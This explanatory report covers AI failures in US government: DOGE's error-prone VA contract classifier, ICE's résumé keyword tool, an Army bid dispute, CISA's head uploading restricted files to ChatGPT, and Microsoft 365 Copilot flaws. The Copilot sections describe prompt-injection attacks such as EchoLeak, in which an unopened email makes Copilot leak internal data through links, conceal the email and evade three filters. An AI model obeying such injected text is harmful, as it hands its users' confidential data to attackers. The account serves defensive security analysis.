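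The prompt didn't explain what made a consultant necessary, what counted as core medical work or how to recognise a reasonable price. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that deciding which jobs could move in-house takes "a very sophisticated understanding" of medical care, management and staffing. The model had no information about the VA's staffing, but it flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA employees could easily do. The VA had a hiring freeze at the time, and the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 workers. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might do some of the contracted work better.

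The prompt also contained nothing about the VA's legal duties, such as which contracts federal law requires, or about which contracts the department can't run without. The model labeled a core part of the VA's purchasing system "munchable."

### Cancel when in doubt

One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, at several VA medical centres. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices". The model entered "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract. It then assumed that the work was administrative and, "without evidence" of direct clinical support, classified the contract as munchable.

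This is probably the program's worst fault, because it made missing information a reason to cancel. The software left out most of the contract, the model found no sign of patient care in the rest, and the contract went on the list. One more rule, sending every contract with empty fields to a person, would have prevented this.

The model also flagged internet service for VA offices as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". The prompt's opening lines told the model to spare computer infrastructure that directly supports patient care, according to the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's work that includes the prompt's wording. The prompt therefore contained instructions that could justify either keeping or cutting the internet contract, and the model could not check whether the connection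 served a ward or a back office.

In another case, the model flagged a contract even though its output described the services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing". It classed them as an administrative "soft service". A better model might well have flagged the contract too, because doing so followed the instructions.

The revisions to the prompt made matters worse. Lavingia thought one passage dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the script wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification prompted by a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. These changes could only make the list of flagged contracts longer.

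The old model was partly at fault, but the weakest component was the software around it, above all the prompt and the rule that cut off the text. A current model could read the whole contract, would be very unlikely to give 1,100 contracts the same wrong price, and would probably have saved the ceiling lifts. But it would still have to guess what "necessary" meant, and it would have no information about the hiring freeze unless someone supplied it.

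### From the list to the cancellations

Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". In a later statement, which ProPublica also reported, he described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by VA employees, including the specialists responsible for each contract.

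If those reviews were as careful as he said, they could have caught most of the errors, since ward staff know what a ceiling lift is for. Some VA staff told ProPublica about hastier reviews earlier in the year, when employees sometimes got very little time to defend contracts DOGE had picked out, in one case a few hours. An internal email limited the defence to one sentence of no more than 255 characters. These examples show what the VA had recently accepted as a review, but they predate Lavingia's program and so don't show how staff reviewed his list.

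The time limit may have mattered more than the length limit. The two sentences in the contract that explain the ceiling lifts total 190 characters, so they would have fit. But someone who knew about them had to be asked before the deadline. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica they couldn't even see who made the final decisions.

The number of contracts the VA cancelled because of the munchable list is unknown. The department said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall, and Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the list.

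Two dozen is a weaker link than it sounds. Suppose the VA had picked its 600 cancellations at random from all 76,000 contracts, without ever looking at the list of 2,000. The expected overlap would be

2,000 × 600 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 16

A confirmed overlap of 24 is therefore not much more than chance would produce. The real overlap could be far larger, because reporters had to confirm each cancellation one by one and the VA's own lists were incomplete and full of errors. DOGE's public claims are not reliable enough to fill the gaps. According to Defense News (2026), a GAO review of DOGE's published savings found that DOGE had claimed $1.76 billion from ending a military health contract that the Defense Department never ended.

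The confirmed cancellations include the maintenance of a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments, blood sample analysis for a VA research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing care. Kasperowicz said that ending contracts would not harm care or benefits. The VA secretary, Doug Collins, had told Congress in May that the department had not cancelled contracts that "directly support Veterans", according to a letter on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's website. Like the prompt, that assurance covers only direct support, so it leaves out contracts such as the gene sequencer's maintenance, which help patients indirectly.

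Benjamin Ambrose, a contractor whose job had been to fix glitches between VA systems that kept veterans from getting benefits, told a Senate forum in June 2025 that nobody at the VA was left to do that work after his contract was cancelled. ProPublica's account of the forum doesn't connect his contract to the munchable list. The program's errors and the lost services are both documented, but no documented case yet shows a VA official cancelling a contract because of the label.

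At the forum, Senator Richard Blumenthal criticized the program for using AI to "identify keywords" that led to "wholesale slashing", as quoted in Washington Technology's *Democrats raise alarm over AI-driven contract cuts at VA* (2025). His description is not quite accurate, because the program asked a model to judge a passage of text, which is harder to predict than a keyword search. Blumenthal and Senator Angus King then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, including AI's role in them, ProPublica reported. By then, DOGE had dismissed Lavingia after he gave a magazine interview about his work. VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the program.

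### The word "officer" on a résumé

The ICE error does seem to have been caused by a keyword. *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (NBC News, January 2026) reported that an AI error had sent many new recruits to their posts without proper training while the agency was racing to add 10,000 officers. The tool was supposed to find applicants with law enforcement experience, who needed only four weeks of online training. Everyone else had to spend eight weeks at a federal academy in Georgia, where the course covers immigration law and how to handle a gun properly, according to Gizmodo.

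The tool classed anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as experienced, including compliance officers and people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. It classed most of the new applicants as experienced, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which relayed the NBC report.

NBC's two sources were unnamed law enforcement officials who knew about the error. They said ICE discovered it in mid-autumn 2025 and began checking new hires' résumés by hand and bringing the misplaced recruits back to the academy. They also said field offices give new officers more training before they go out on the street, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. But they didn't know how many recruits had taken the wrong course or how many had already been sent out to make arrests. The Department of Homeland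 Security, which oversees ICE, did not immediately respond to The Independent's request for comment.

The reported failure has a specific and believable cause, and no documented injury. The correction also supports the account, because an agency would be unlikely to recall recruits to Georgia over an error that hadn't happened, but the same two officials are the source for both. People caught the error only after recruits had reached the field offices.

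The officials called the tool AI without saying what kind it was. It may have been a keyword filter sold as AI, though such filters are very old technology. It may instead have been a language model with a carelessly worded instruction to look for "officers", though most language models can tell a compliance officer from a police officer. ICE could fix a filter by editing a line. To fix a language model, it would have to rewrite the instruction and test it on many résumés, because another unusual job title could cause the same mistake.

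The wrong label may also have led to weaker background checks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites an ICE unit chief who said that new hires were leaving for training before the agency had verified their identities and criminal histories. Recruits with law enforcement experience faced even less scrutiny. If this was already happening in the autumn of 2025, a compliance officer misplaced by the tool could have skipped half the training and part of the background check because of one word. This is an inference, since the Inquirer describes ICE's vetting in general. In July 2026, ICE lengthened its academy course and told past graduates to take more training, a change that covers far more people than the tool misplaced.

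### 10,000 invented applicants

A rule can find nearly everyone it is meant to find and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply to ICE, and 1,000 of them have law enforcement experience. A tool flags every résumé that contains "officer". It catches 980 of the experienced applicants and misses 20 who wrote "deputy" or "trooper". It also flags 3,600 applicants without that experience, because they have been loan or compliance officers or say they want to be ICE officers.

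| | Experienced | Not experienced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for the short course | 980 | 3,600 | 4,580 |
| Sent to the academy | 20 | 5,400 | 5,420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of people a tool should flag that it does flag. *Precision* is the share of people it flags that it should have flagged.

recall = 980 ÷ 1,000 = 98%

precision = 980 ÷ 4,580 ≈ 21%

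Nearly four in five people on the short course would lack the experience that the course takes for granted.

The developers could easily test this tool and miss the problem. If they tried it on the résumés of 50 serving police officers, it would get about 49 right, and they might report that it was 98% accurate. But that test measures only recall. To estimate precision, they would have to read résumés that the tool had flagged. Ten would be enough to reveal the problem, because the chance that ten flagged résumés drawn at random all belong to experienced officers is 0.214¹⁰, or about one in five million.

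Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of experienced officers among all applicants:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The false alarm rate is the share of inexperienced applicants whom the tool flags, here 3,600 of 9,000, or 40%. The tool's precision is 21% when 10% of applicants are experienced, as in the example. It would be 71% if half were experienced, and about 5% if only 2% were. A tool that had worked tolerably when most applicants came from police departments would therefore get much worse during a recruitment drive that attracted newcomers, even if the software stayed the same. It is unknown whether this happened at ICE, but a drive to hire 10,000 people is the kind of event that changes the share of experienced applicants.

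Suppose the agency tried a narrower rule that looked for a past job with a police force, and that it flagged 900 of the experienced applicants and 180 of the others. Recall would drop to 90% and precision would rise to 83%. Eighty more experienced officers would sit through eight weeks of training when they needed four, but 3,420 fewer beginners would miss the academy. Almost any agency that saw these numbers would likely accept the trade, but it couldn't work them out from the 98% recall alone.

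Nobody can calculate the precision of the VA's program, because nobody has established which contracts should have been canceled, but base rates are a reason for caution. Suppose that 1% of the VA's 76,000 contracts, or 760, were truly wasteful, and a program found 90% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. It would list about 2,190 contracts, close to the length of the real list, and more than two thirds of them would be worth keeping. The real program, with its undefined terms and cut-off text, could easily have wrongly flagged more than 2%. VA staff who read "munchable" as a finding, when it was at best a lead, would have started every review by wrongly presuming that the contract was wasteful.

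### An allegation against the Army

A dispute over an Army contract shows how hard it is for an outsider to establish that an agency used AI to sort bids. TRAX International lost a contract for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico to Southwest Range Services, which bid about $449 million against TRAX's $420 million. TRAX sued in the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026. It alleges that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made TRAX's bid look weaker than it was, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026).

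The Army admits that its evaluators made one error, which was to mark TRAX down for planning to manage the staff handover by mirroring the missile range's own organisation. In its lawsuit, TRAX calls the mark a "classic AI hallucination" and says it included made-up references to its proposal that no evaluator checked.

GAO, which also hears disputes over federal contracts, had already denied TRAX's protest in May. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) found that the mistakenly assigned weakness had not caused TRAX to lose the contract, because the official who chose the winner relied on the strengths of the rival bid and did not discuss the weakness when explaining the choice. The decision doesn't mention AI, and it records TRAX's argument that its proposal referred to "mirroring" once, in a different section. The error by itself is poor evidence of AI use, because a tired evaluator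 with three long proposals to read could attach a word from one section to another, just as a language model could.

The Army says that the official who chose the winner did not use AI. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that, according to TRAX, the Army refused to say whether the evaluation board had used it. The board's use matters more because TRAX says the official simply adopted the board's findings. If so, a weakness made up by an AI tool could have entered the board's report and then the decision, even if the official did not use AI.

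The Army has declined to comment on the case, which appears to be still pending. In an earlier challenge of the same kind, another contractor, Salient CRGT, claimed that part of the Defense Department had let AI evaluate bids in place of employees. GAO treated the claim as abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026. No federal purchasing rule specifically governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, so a losing bidder has trouble finding out whether an AI tool was used, let alone whether it made a mistake. TRAX may get further than Salient did, because if its lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, it can seek the Army's records on the evaluation board's use of AI.

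## Sensitive files in a public chatbot: the head of CISA and ChatGPT

An agency can lose control of information when its staff enter it into a chatbot, even if every answer is right. On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. He was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks against hackers.

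None of the files was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", a label agencies put on unclassified material they want to keep from the public. There is no evidence that anyone outside OpenAI has seen them, but OpenAI is not part of the government, so the upload was still a disclosure.

### An exception for the acting director

DHS began letting employees use commercial chatbots in 2023, but only with public information, according to *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (Boyce, 2024). The same document announced the department's own chatbot, DHSChat. In May 2025 DHS abruptly cut off all commercial AI tools because it suspected staff of using them with sensitive data, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a Reuters report.

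Three officials told Politico that Gottumukkala asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived at CISA that same month. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which relays Politico's account, quotes one official as saying that he "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the access. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) treats the case as shadow AI, which usually means tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The label doesn't quite fit, because Gottumukkala had approval to use ChatGPT, though it is unclear whether that approval covered files with this marking.

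He very probably had a safer option, DHSChat. In June 2025, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) told members of the Coast Guard, another part of DHS, to stop using commercial chatbots for work immediately. They could use DHSChat instead, including for "official use only" material. If the whole Coast Guard had DHSChat by then, the head of CISA could almost certainly have got it too. He may have wanted a more capable model, but CISA's statement gives no reason for the exception.

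### Alerts in August, last use in July

Politico's sources said DHS's security sensors detected the uploads and raised several automated alerts, some in the first week of August 2025. CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception granted to some employees. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, also pointed out that these dates don't match.

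Both dates can be right only if the alerts came at least two weeks after the uploads, which would be very slow for an automated system. The difference matters because an upload in August might have fallen outside the exception. The sensors' logs should settle the question, but DHS has not released them.

McCarthy said that the head of CISA had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Her quoted remarks confirm the use but don't mention the marked files. The evidence for those files comes from four unnamed DHS officials, who gave specific details about the alerts and the meetings that followed. Their accounts are credible evidence of a disclosure, but they don't establish that it caused any damage.

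The sensors did better than the VA's safety reporting system, which contained no mention of AI. They detected the problem within weeks at most, even though the user ran the agency. But an alert sent after a file has left the network can only start an investigation. To prevent the disclosure, the software would have had to block the upload until someone approved it.

Senior DHS officials, including the acting general counsel and the chief information officer, then assessed the possible harm. Gottumukkala met with officials to go over what he had uploaded. DHS policy calls for investigating the cause and effects of such an exposure and deciding on discipline, which can range from retraining to losing a security clearance. The review's conclusions are not public.

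Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on February 5 and asked for answers by February 19. He wanted the reason for the exception, its intended and actual scope, every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. No reply appears to be public.

A week after Grassley's deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, would replace him. The reassignment doesn't show that the review found a violation. Cybersecurity Dive listed several other controversies from Gottumukkala's time at CISA, including a failed polygraph test, and quoted a DHS official who said he had done "a remarkable job".

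### What happens to an uploaded file

When someone uploads a file to a public chatbot, the file goes to the chatbot company's servers, where software extracts the text and adds it to the prompt. Encryption protects the file on the way, but the company's systems must decrypt it before the model can read it. The company then has a copy, and the main risks come from what happens to that copy.

ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or must keep them for security or legal reasons. An agency can't delete chats from an employee's personal account. If the benefits examiner pastes Ruth Salas's file into her own ChatGPT account and then changes jobs, the file stays in the account, and the agency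 may not know it is there.

Training is a separate step that OpenAI carries out later on text it has collected, so uploading a file doesn't by itself change the model. OpenAI uses chats from its Free, Plus and Pro plans for training unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training*. "Temporary" chats are also exempt, and training is off by default on business plans.

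TechRepublic notes that information uploaded to ChatGPT, which had more than 800 million users, may help improve answers for other users. This risk is real but probably small for a single contracting file, which a model would tend to recall poorly. However, models do sometimes memorise rare passages, and a company can't easily remove one document from a trained model.

A provider's employees may need to see chats to investigate abuse or answer a legal demand. OpenAI told users in 2025 that only a small number of legal and security staff could access the chats it was holding under a court order, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Even if the company enforces such limits well, the agency doesn't choose or vet the people who can see the chats.

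*Legal demands.* That court order came from a lawsuit, unrelated to DHS, that The New York Times brought against OpenAI. It required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and it was in force from May to September 2025, when Gottumukkala made his uploads. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans but not the Enterprise plan. If he uploaded a file on July 15 and deleted the chat that day, OpenAI would normally have removed it by August 14. On any of the covered plans, OpenAI would have had to keep it for at least six more weeks.

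Because of the order, even a quick request to OpenAI, of the kind Grassley asked about, might not have removed the files. The order did not give the newspaper the chats, and OpenAI said it stored them in a separate, secure system. CISA has not said which plan Gottumukkala used, whether he had turned off training or whether he deleted the chats.

Each extra copy of a file gives attackers another place to steal it from. They could break into the company's systems, or steal one user's password and read the saved chats. Password theft may be the greater worry for a head of CISA, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to target his accounts. They could learn from a contracting file which security products an agency is buying, though the contents of these particular files are unknown.

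### What government hosting changes

TechRepublic reports that DHSChat keeps what users enter inside federal networks. This removes most of the risks above, because no outside company holds a copy. The agency still has to protect its own copy.

| Risk | Personal account on a public chatbot | Chatbot hosted on government networks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The company keeps chats, and the user decides when to delete them | The agency keeps chats and sets the rules for deletion |
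| Training | Often on unless the user opts out | The outside company gets no text to train on |
| Access by staff | Some of the company's employees | Agency staff and contractors with access |
| Legal demands | Courts can reach the text through the company, even in unrelated cases | Courts, Congress and records requests reach the agency directly |
| Breach | Through the company or the user's account | Through the agency's network or the user's account |
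| False output | Remains | Remains |

DHSChat lets staff upload up to 20 documents, save their chats and share a workspace with up to 10 colleagues. These features are useful, but they also create risks inside the agency. If a colleague in the workspace isn't authorized to see one of the documents, the agency has an internal leak, even though nothing has left its network. A chatbot that reads 20 files together can also combine details that are harmless separately into a summary more sensitive than any of the files. Hosting the chatbot internally doesn't stop an attacker from extracting data by prompt injection.

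The approved tools also differ in what information users may enter. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* allows personal information and sensitive law enforcement material in DHSChat, but not in the Army's CamoGPT or the Air Force's NIPRGPT. It allows "official use only" files in all three. A Coast Guard member who knows only that a chatbot is government-approved could enter a colleague's medical details into one that isn't authorized to receive them.

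Many agency tools fall between the two columns of the table, because they run on government systems but send each prompt to a company's model. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on text sent this way. But customers who want it to retain none of that text need its prior approval and must accept extra requirements. An agency therefore has to check where its chatbot sends the prompt and the contract's terms for retaining it. The product's name is little help, since agencies can now buy versions of ChatGPT with very different terms from the public one.

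### GAO's review of privacy guidance

OMB, which sets AI policy for the whole government, has given agencies little specific help with these risks, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For this review, GAO held a three-day online panel in January 2025 with 12 experts, three each from federal agencies, academia, nongovernmental groups and private industry. Its analysts used the transcripts to list 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. They set aside three challenges that OMB could not be expected to solve, such as gaps in the law, and compared the other 10 with five OMB guidance documents.

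OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten challenges, which were the shortage of skilled staff and the difficulty of expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place. It partly addressed the other eight. For example, OMB tells agencies to test AI before deployment, but not how to do so without exposing sensitive data. It tells them to keep track of their data, but not how to store sensitive records so they can be separated from the rest. It also doesn't suggest ways to measure how well an AI system protects privacy, or explain how to cover AI in the privacy assessments agencies must do for their computer systems.

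OMB required agencies to update their privacy policies for AI by December 29, 2025, but didn't specify which privacy risks to consider. In its memo, OMB lists factors that can make AI riskier and acknowledges that the list leaves out privacy. Agencies had already asked for more help. In a 2022 GAO report, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies said they had trouble applying privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI, and 13 of the 20 blamed a lack of guidance or expertise.

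GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks for agencies to consider. It also recommended that OMB issue guidance, or help agencies share information, on the eight challenges OMB had only partly addressed. OMB did not comment on the draft, and GAO still listed both recommendations as open in April 2026.

The review is good evidence of gaps in OMB's documents, but it didn't measure how often agencies leak data through AI. Its list of risks only partly covers the CISA case, because it includes weak data security and the difficulty of removing data from AI systems but not an employee sending a restricted file to a public chatbot.

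The same is true of some of the remedies. GAO faulted OMB for not naming tools such as differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to a calculation so that its result reveals very little about any one person. In its basic form, it guarantees that for every possible set of results

probability with her record ≤ e^ε × probability without her record

and the same with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy but requires more noise, so the results are less accurate. With ε = 0.1, adding Ruth Salas's record could make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This could protect her if an agency trained a model on thousands of benefits files. It would do nothing for a file that an examiner pastes into a chatbot, because the company receives the original text.

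More guidance might not have stopped Gottumukkala either, because DHS already blocked ChatGPT for most employees and CISA made an exception for him. The department has since given its chief AI officer much wider power to make exceptions. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the department's revised AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets that officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses.

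A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks a capable official could find a justification for almost any waiver. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy office and has no expiry date. Both were mainly worried about surveillance, but the waiver power covers the whole directive. CISA did say that Gottumukkala's exception was temporary.

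## Instructions hidden in an email: the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

Gottumukkala disclosed files by uploading them, but an outsider can sometimes extract an organisation's data without any mistake by its staff. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams. An attacker could steal internal data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee never opened it. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The researchers showed that the attack worked, and Microsoft fixed the flaw before they published. There is no known case of anyone using it against a real victim.

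### Why a model can't tell orders from reading matter

A language model receives its standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved emails as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the standing instructions and train the model to give them priority, but this only makes the model more likely to follow those instructions. Nothing in the model checks whether a sentence came from someone authorized to give it instructions.

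Older software had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Early sites pasted whatever a visitor typed straight into the command, so someone who typed a fragment of SQL into the surname box could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the database a complete command with an empty slot for the visitor's text. The database treats anything in the slot only as a value to look up, so if a visitor types SQL as a surname, it searches for a person with that name instead of running the SQL.

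Language models don't separate instructions from data. Inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", writes David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train models to ignore them, or label outside text as data. An attacker can get past a filter for known phrases by rewording the instruction. David C thinks these measures can reduce the risk but may never remove it, because they try to impose a distinction that doesn't exist inside the model.

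David C therefore prefers to treat a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them. Designers who assume this will sometimes happen will use ordinary software to limit what the model can reach and do. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says the job may not suit a language model.

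### From an unopened email to a leak

Copilot answers questions about an employee's work by searching the mail and files that the employee can read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs, from Aim's research, an attack in which an outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, the search software retrieves that email along with genuine internal documents. The model follows the instructions and puts sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacts that address automatically, as it would to load a picture, sending the details to the attacker.

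The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. A filter looked for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A second filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them. A third control blocked contact with unapproved websites but allowed a Microsoft service that could relay requests to them. All three tried to detect harmful input or output, but none limited which files the model could use while it was reading a stranger's email.

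The attacker could also tell Copilot not to mention the email. The employee would have seen at most a broken image and had no reason to report it.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim's researchers called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything. On the day of the disclosure, the programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen "in a dozen different products" (Willison, 2025). One earlier attack, which researchers found in February 2024, also targeted Copilot by email. It collected data from the victim's inbox and hid it in a link, which the victim still had to click (*Trust No AI*, 2024). Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

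### How severe it was, and the fix

EchoLeak has two severity scores on the standard ten-point scale. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a score of 9.3, or critical, from Aim. The vulnerability tracker Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5, or high. The lower score assumes that an attacker needs no account and no help from the victim, that they can read confidential data but not change it, and that the damage stays within the system that contains the flaw. The same formula gives 8.6 if the damage spreads to another system, and 9.3 if the attacker can also alter some data. The two scores therefore probably reflect different views of how far the damage could spread, not of how serious the leak was.

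Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, so the flaw stayed at least partly open for about four months. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, which protected every customer at once without any work on their part. But customers depended entirely on Microsoft's schedule, and before the disclosure in June they had no warning that might have led them to restrict Copilot.

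Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw. Its statement is good evidence because Microsoft runs the service and has the best records, but outsiders can't check it. A lack of customer complaints would mean little, since victims would have noticed almost nothing.

### Which agencies were exposed

Copilot is common in government, but public records don't show which agencies let it read their mail. The 102 Copilot entries in the 2025 federal inventory and the VA's clinical use of Copilot Chat both cover several versions. The version matters because EchoLeak depended on Copilot retrieving the attacker's email by itself. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* (Jones, 2025), Copilot Chat in one of the government editions can work from files that users upload, while a separate Copilot licence lets it draw on all of a user's work data.

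A free offer has probably increased the number of agencies with the full version. In September 2025 GSA (2025) announced that customers on Microsoft's G5 plan could have Microsoft 365 Copilot free for up to 12 months. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) put the number of existing G5 users in the millions. Agencies had until September 2026 to opt in, but neither announcement shows how many did.

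Microsoft runs separate government editions of Copilot, and only one was available before the EchoLeak fix. The edition for its Government Community Cloud (GCC) launched in December 2024 and the Pentagon's edition in August 2025, according to Licensing School's *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High*. The edition for GCC-High, a cloud with stricter security requirements, followed in December 2025. The GCC edition was therefore in use throughout the period between Aim's report and the fix, and Microsoft was adding features to it in March and April 2025.

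No public information shows whether the GCC edition had the flaw. It may well have, because the government editions offer the same product in a separate cloud. But they also get features later than the commercial version, so the GCC edition could have lacked one that the attack needed.

Jones lists the protections in GCC-High, which include encryption, storage in the United States, screened American staff and unspecified safeguards against prompt injection. The first three would do little against an attack like EchoLeak, because Copilot is supposed to have access to the data it leaks. Microsoft also turns off Copilot's web searches in GCC-High by default, which keeps search queries inside the agency's cloud but makes answers somewhat worse. EchoLeak did not need a web search, because it sent data out when Copilot's answer was displayed.

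Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to security controls that the federal FedRAMP program already uses, including least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) and limits on where information may flow. These controls are hard to apply to an assistant because its main selling point is that it can search everything its user can.

### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Security companies disclosed several more ways to get data out of Copilot in 2026:

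| Flaw | Made public | What the victim had to do | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | June | Click a link on Microsoft's own domain | Emails, calendar entries and files |
| ChatMate | August | Ask Copilot about a malicious document | The victim's Copilot session, with live control |
| CoSnitch | August | Click a link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts |
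| ReLeak (three flaws) | December | Ask Copilot an ordinary work question | Confidential data available to Copilot |

CoSnitch matters least to agencies because, according to Breached.company (2026), it affected only the consumer version. SearchLeak affected the search tool for organisations. The Next Web noted that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, since the link led to Microsoft. An attacker could also have stolen emailed one-time login codes, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft stated in its advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, that it had fully mitigated the flaw.

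ChatMate gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak did. An EchoLeak email had to contain all the attacker's instructions in advance. Lahav (2026) demonstrated for the security company Rubrik, in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, that a ChatMate attacker could read Copilot's replies and decide what to ask next. An attacker who doesn't know what an agency keeps in its files could start with a broad question and follow up on whatever looked valuable.

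ReLeak is the closest successor to EchoLeak. The same research team found it, now at Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced the three flaws on December 3, and attacks using them again began with an email. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that data could leave through images in an answer, documents that Copilot created, or the tool it uses to run code. The code tool was supposed to have no network connection. Microsoft rated the flaw in the code tool critical, with a score of 8.6.

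Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code tool on September 17, four to seven weeks after the report. It fixed the other two flaws on November 11 and 15, after about three months or more. Cato knows of no affected customers. Its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but an unopened email did get past Microsoft's injection defences in three new ways.

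It is not public whether the government editions had any of the 2026 flaws, but they did have some of the same features. GCC-High launched without the code tool, but all three government editions had it by April 2026, according to *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026). Getting features later may have accidentally given agencies some protection, which they lose as Microsoft brings the government editions up to date.

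### Three conditions for theft

Willison calls the combination that makes these thefts possible the "lethal trifecta": an assistant has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. If any one of these is missing, an injected instruction can still spoil an answer, but it can't deliver private data to the attacker. An agency that answers mail from the public has a use for an assistant with all three.

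Without access to private data, the benefits agency's assistant could sort Ruth Salas's letter about her missing $212 by topic and draft a general explanation of how payments are calculated. It could not tell her why her own payment fell, so an examiner would have to look that up and write the paragraph that answers her question. This arrangement is reasonable for simple enquiries, but it loses most of the time savings on hard ones.

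Blocking outside text would reduce Copilot's usefulness more. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages away from Copilot after EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that an assistant with this restriction may miss relevant information. A legal office that uses Copilot mainly on its own memos might hardly notice, but a mailroom's job is to handle external messages. Blocking new email would also leave older outside text in the files, such as doctors' reports and employers' statements.

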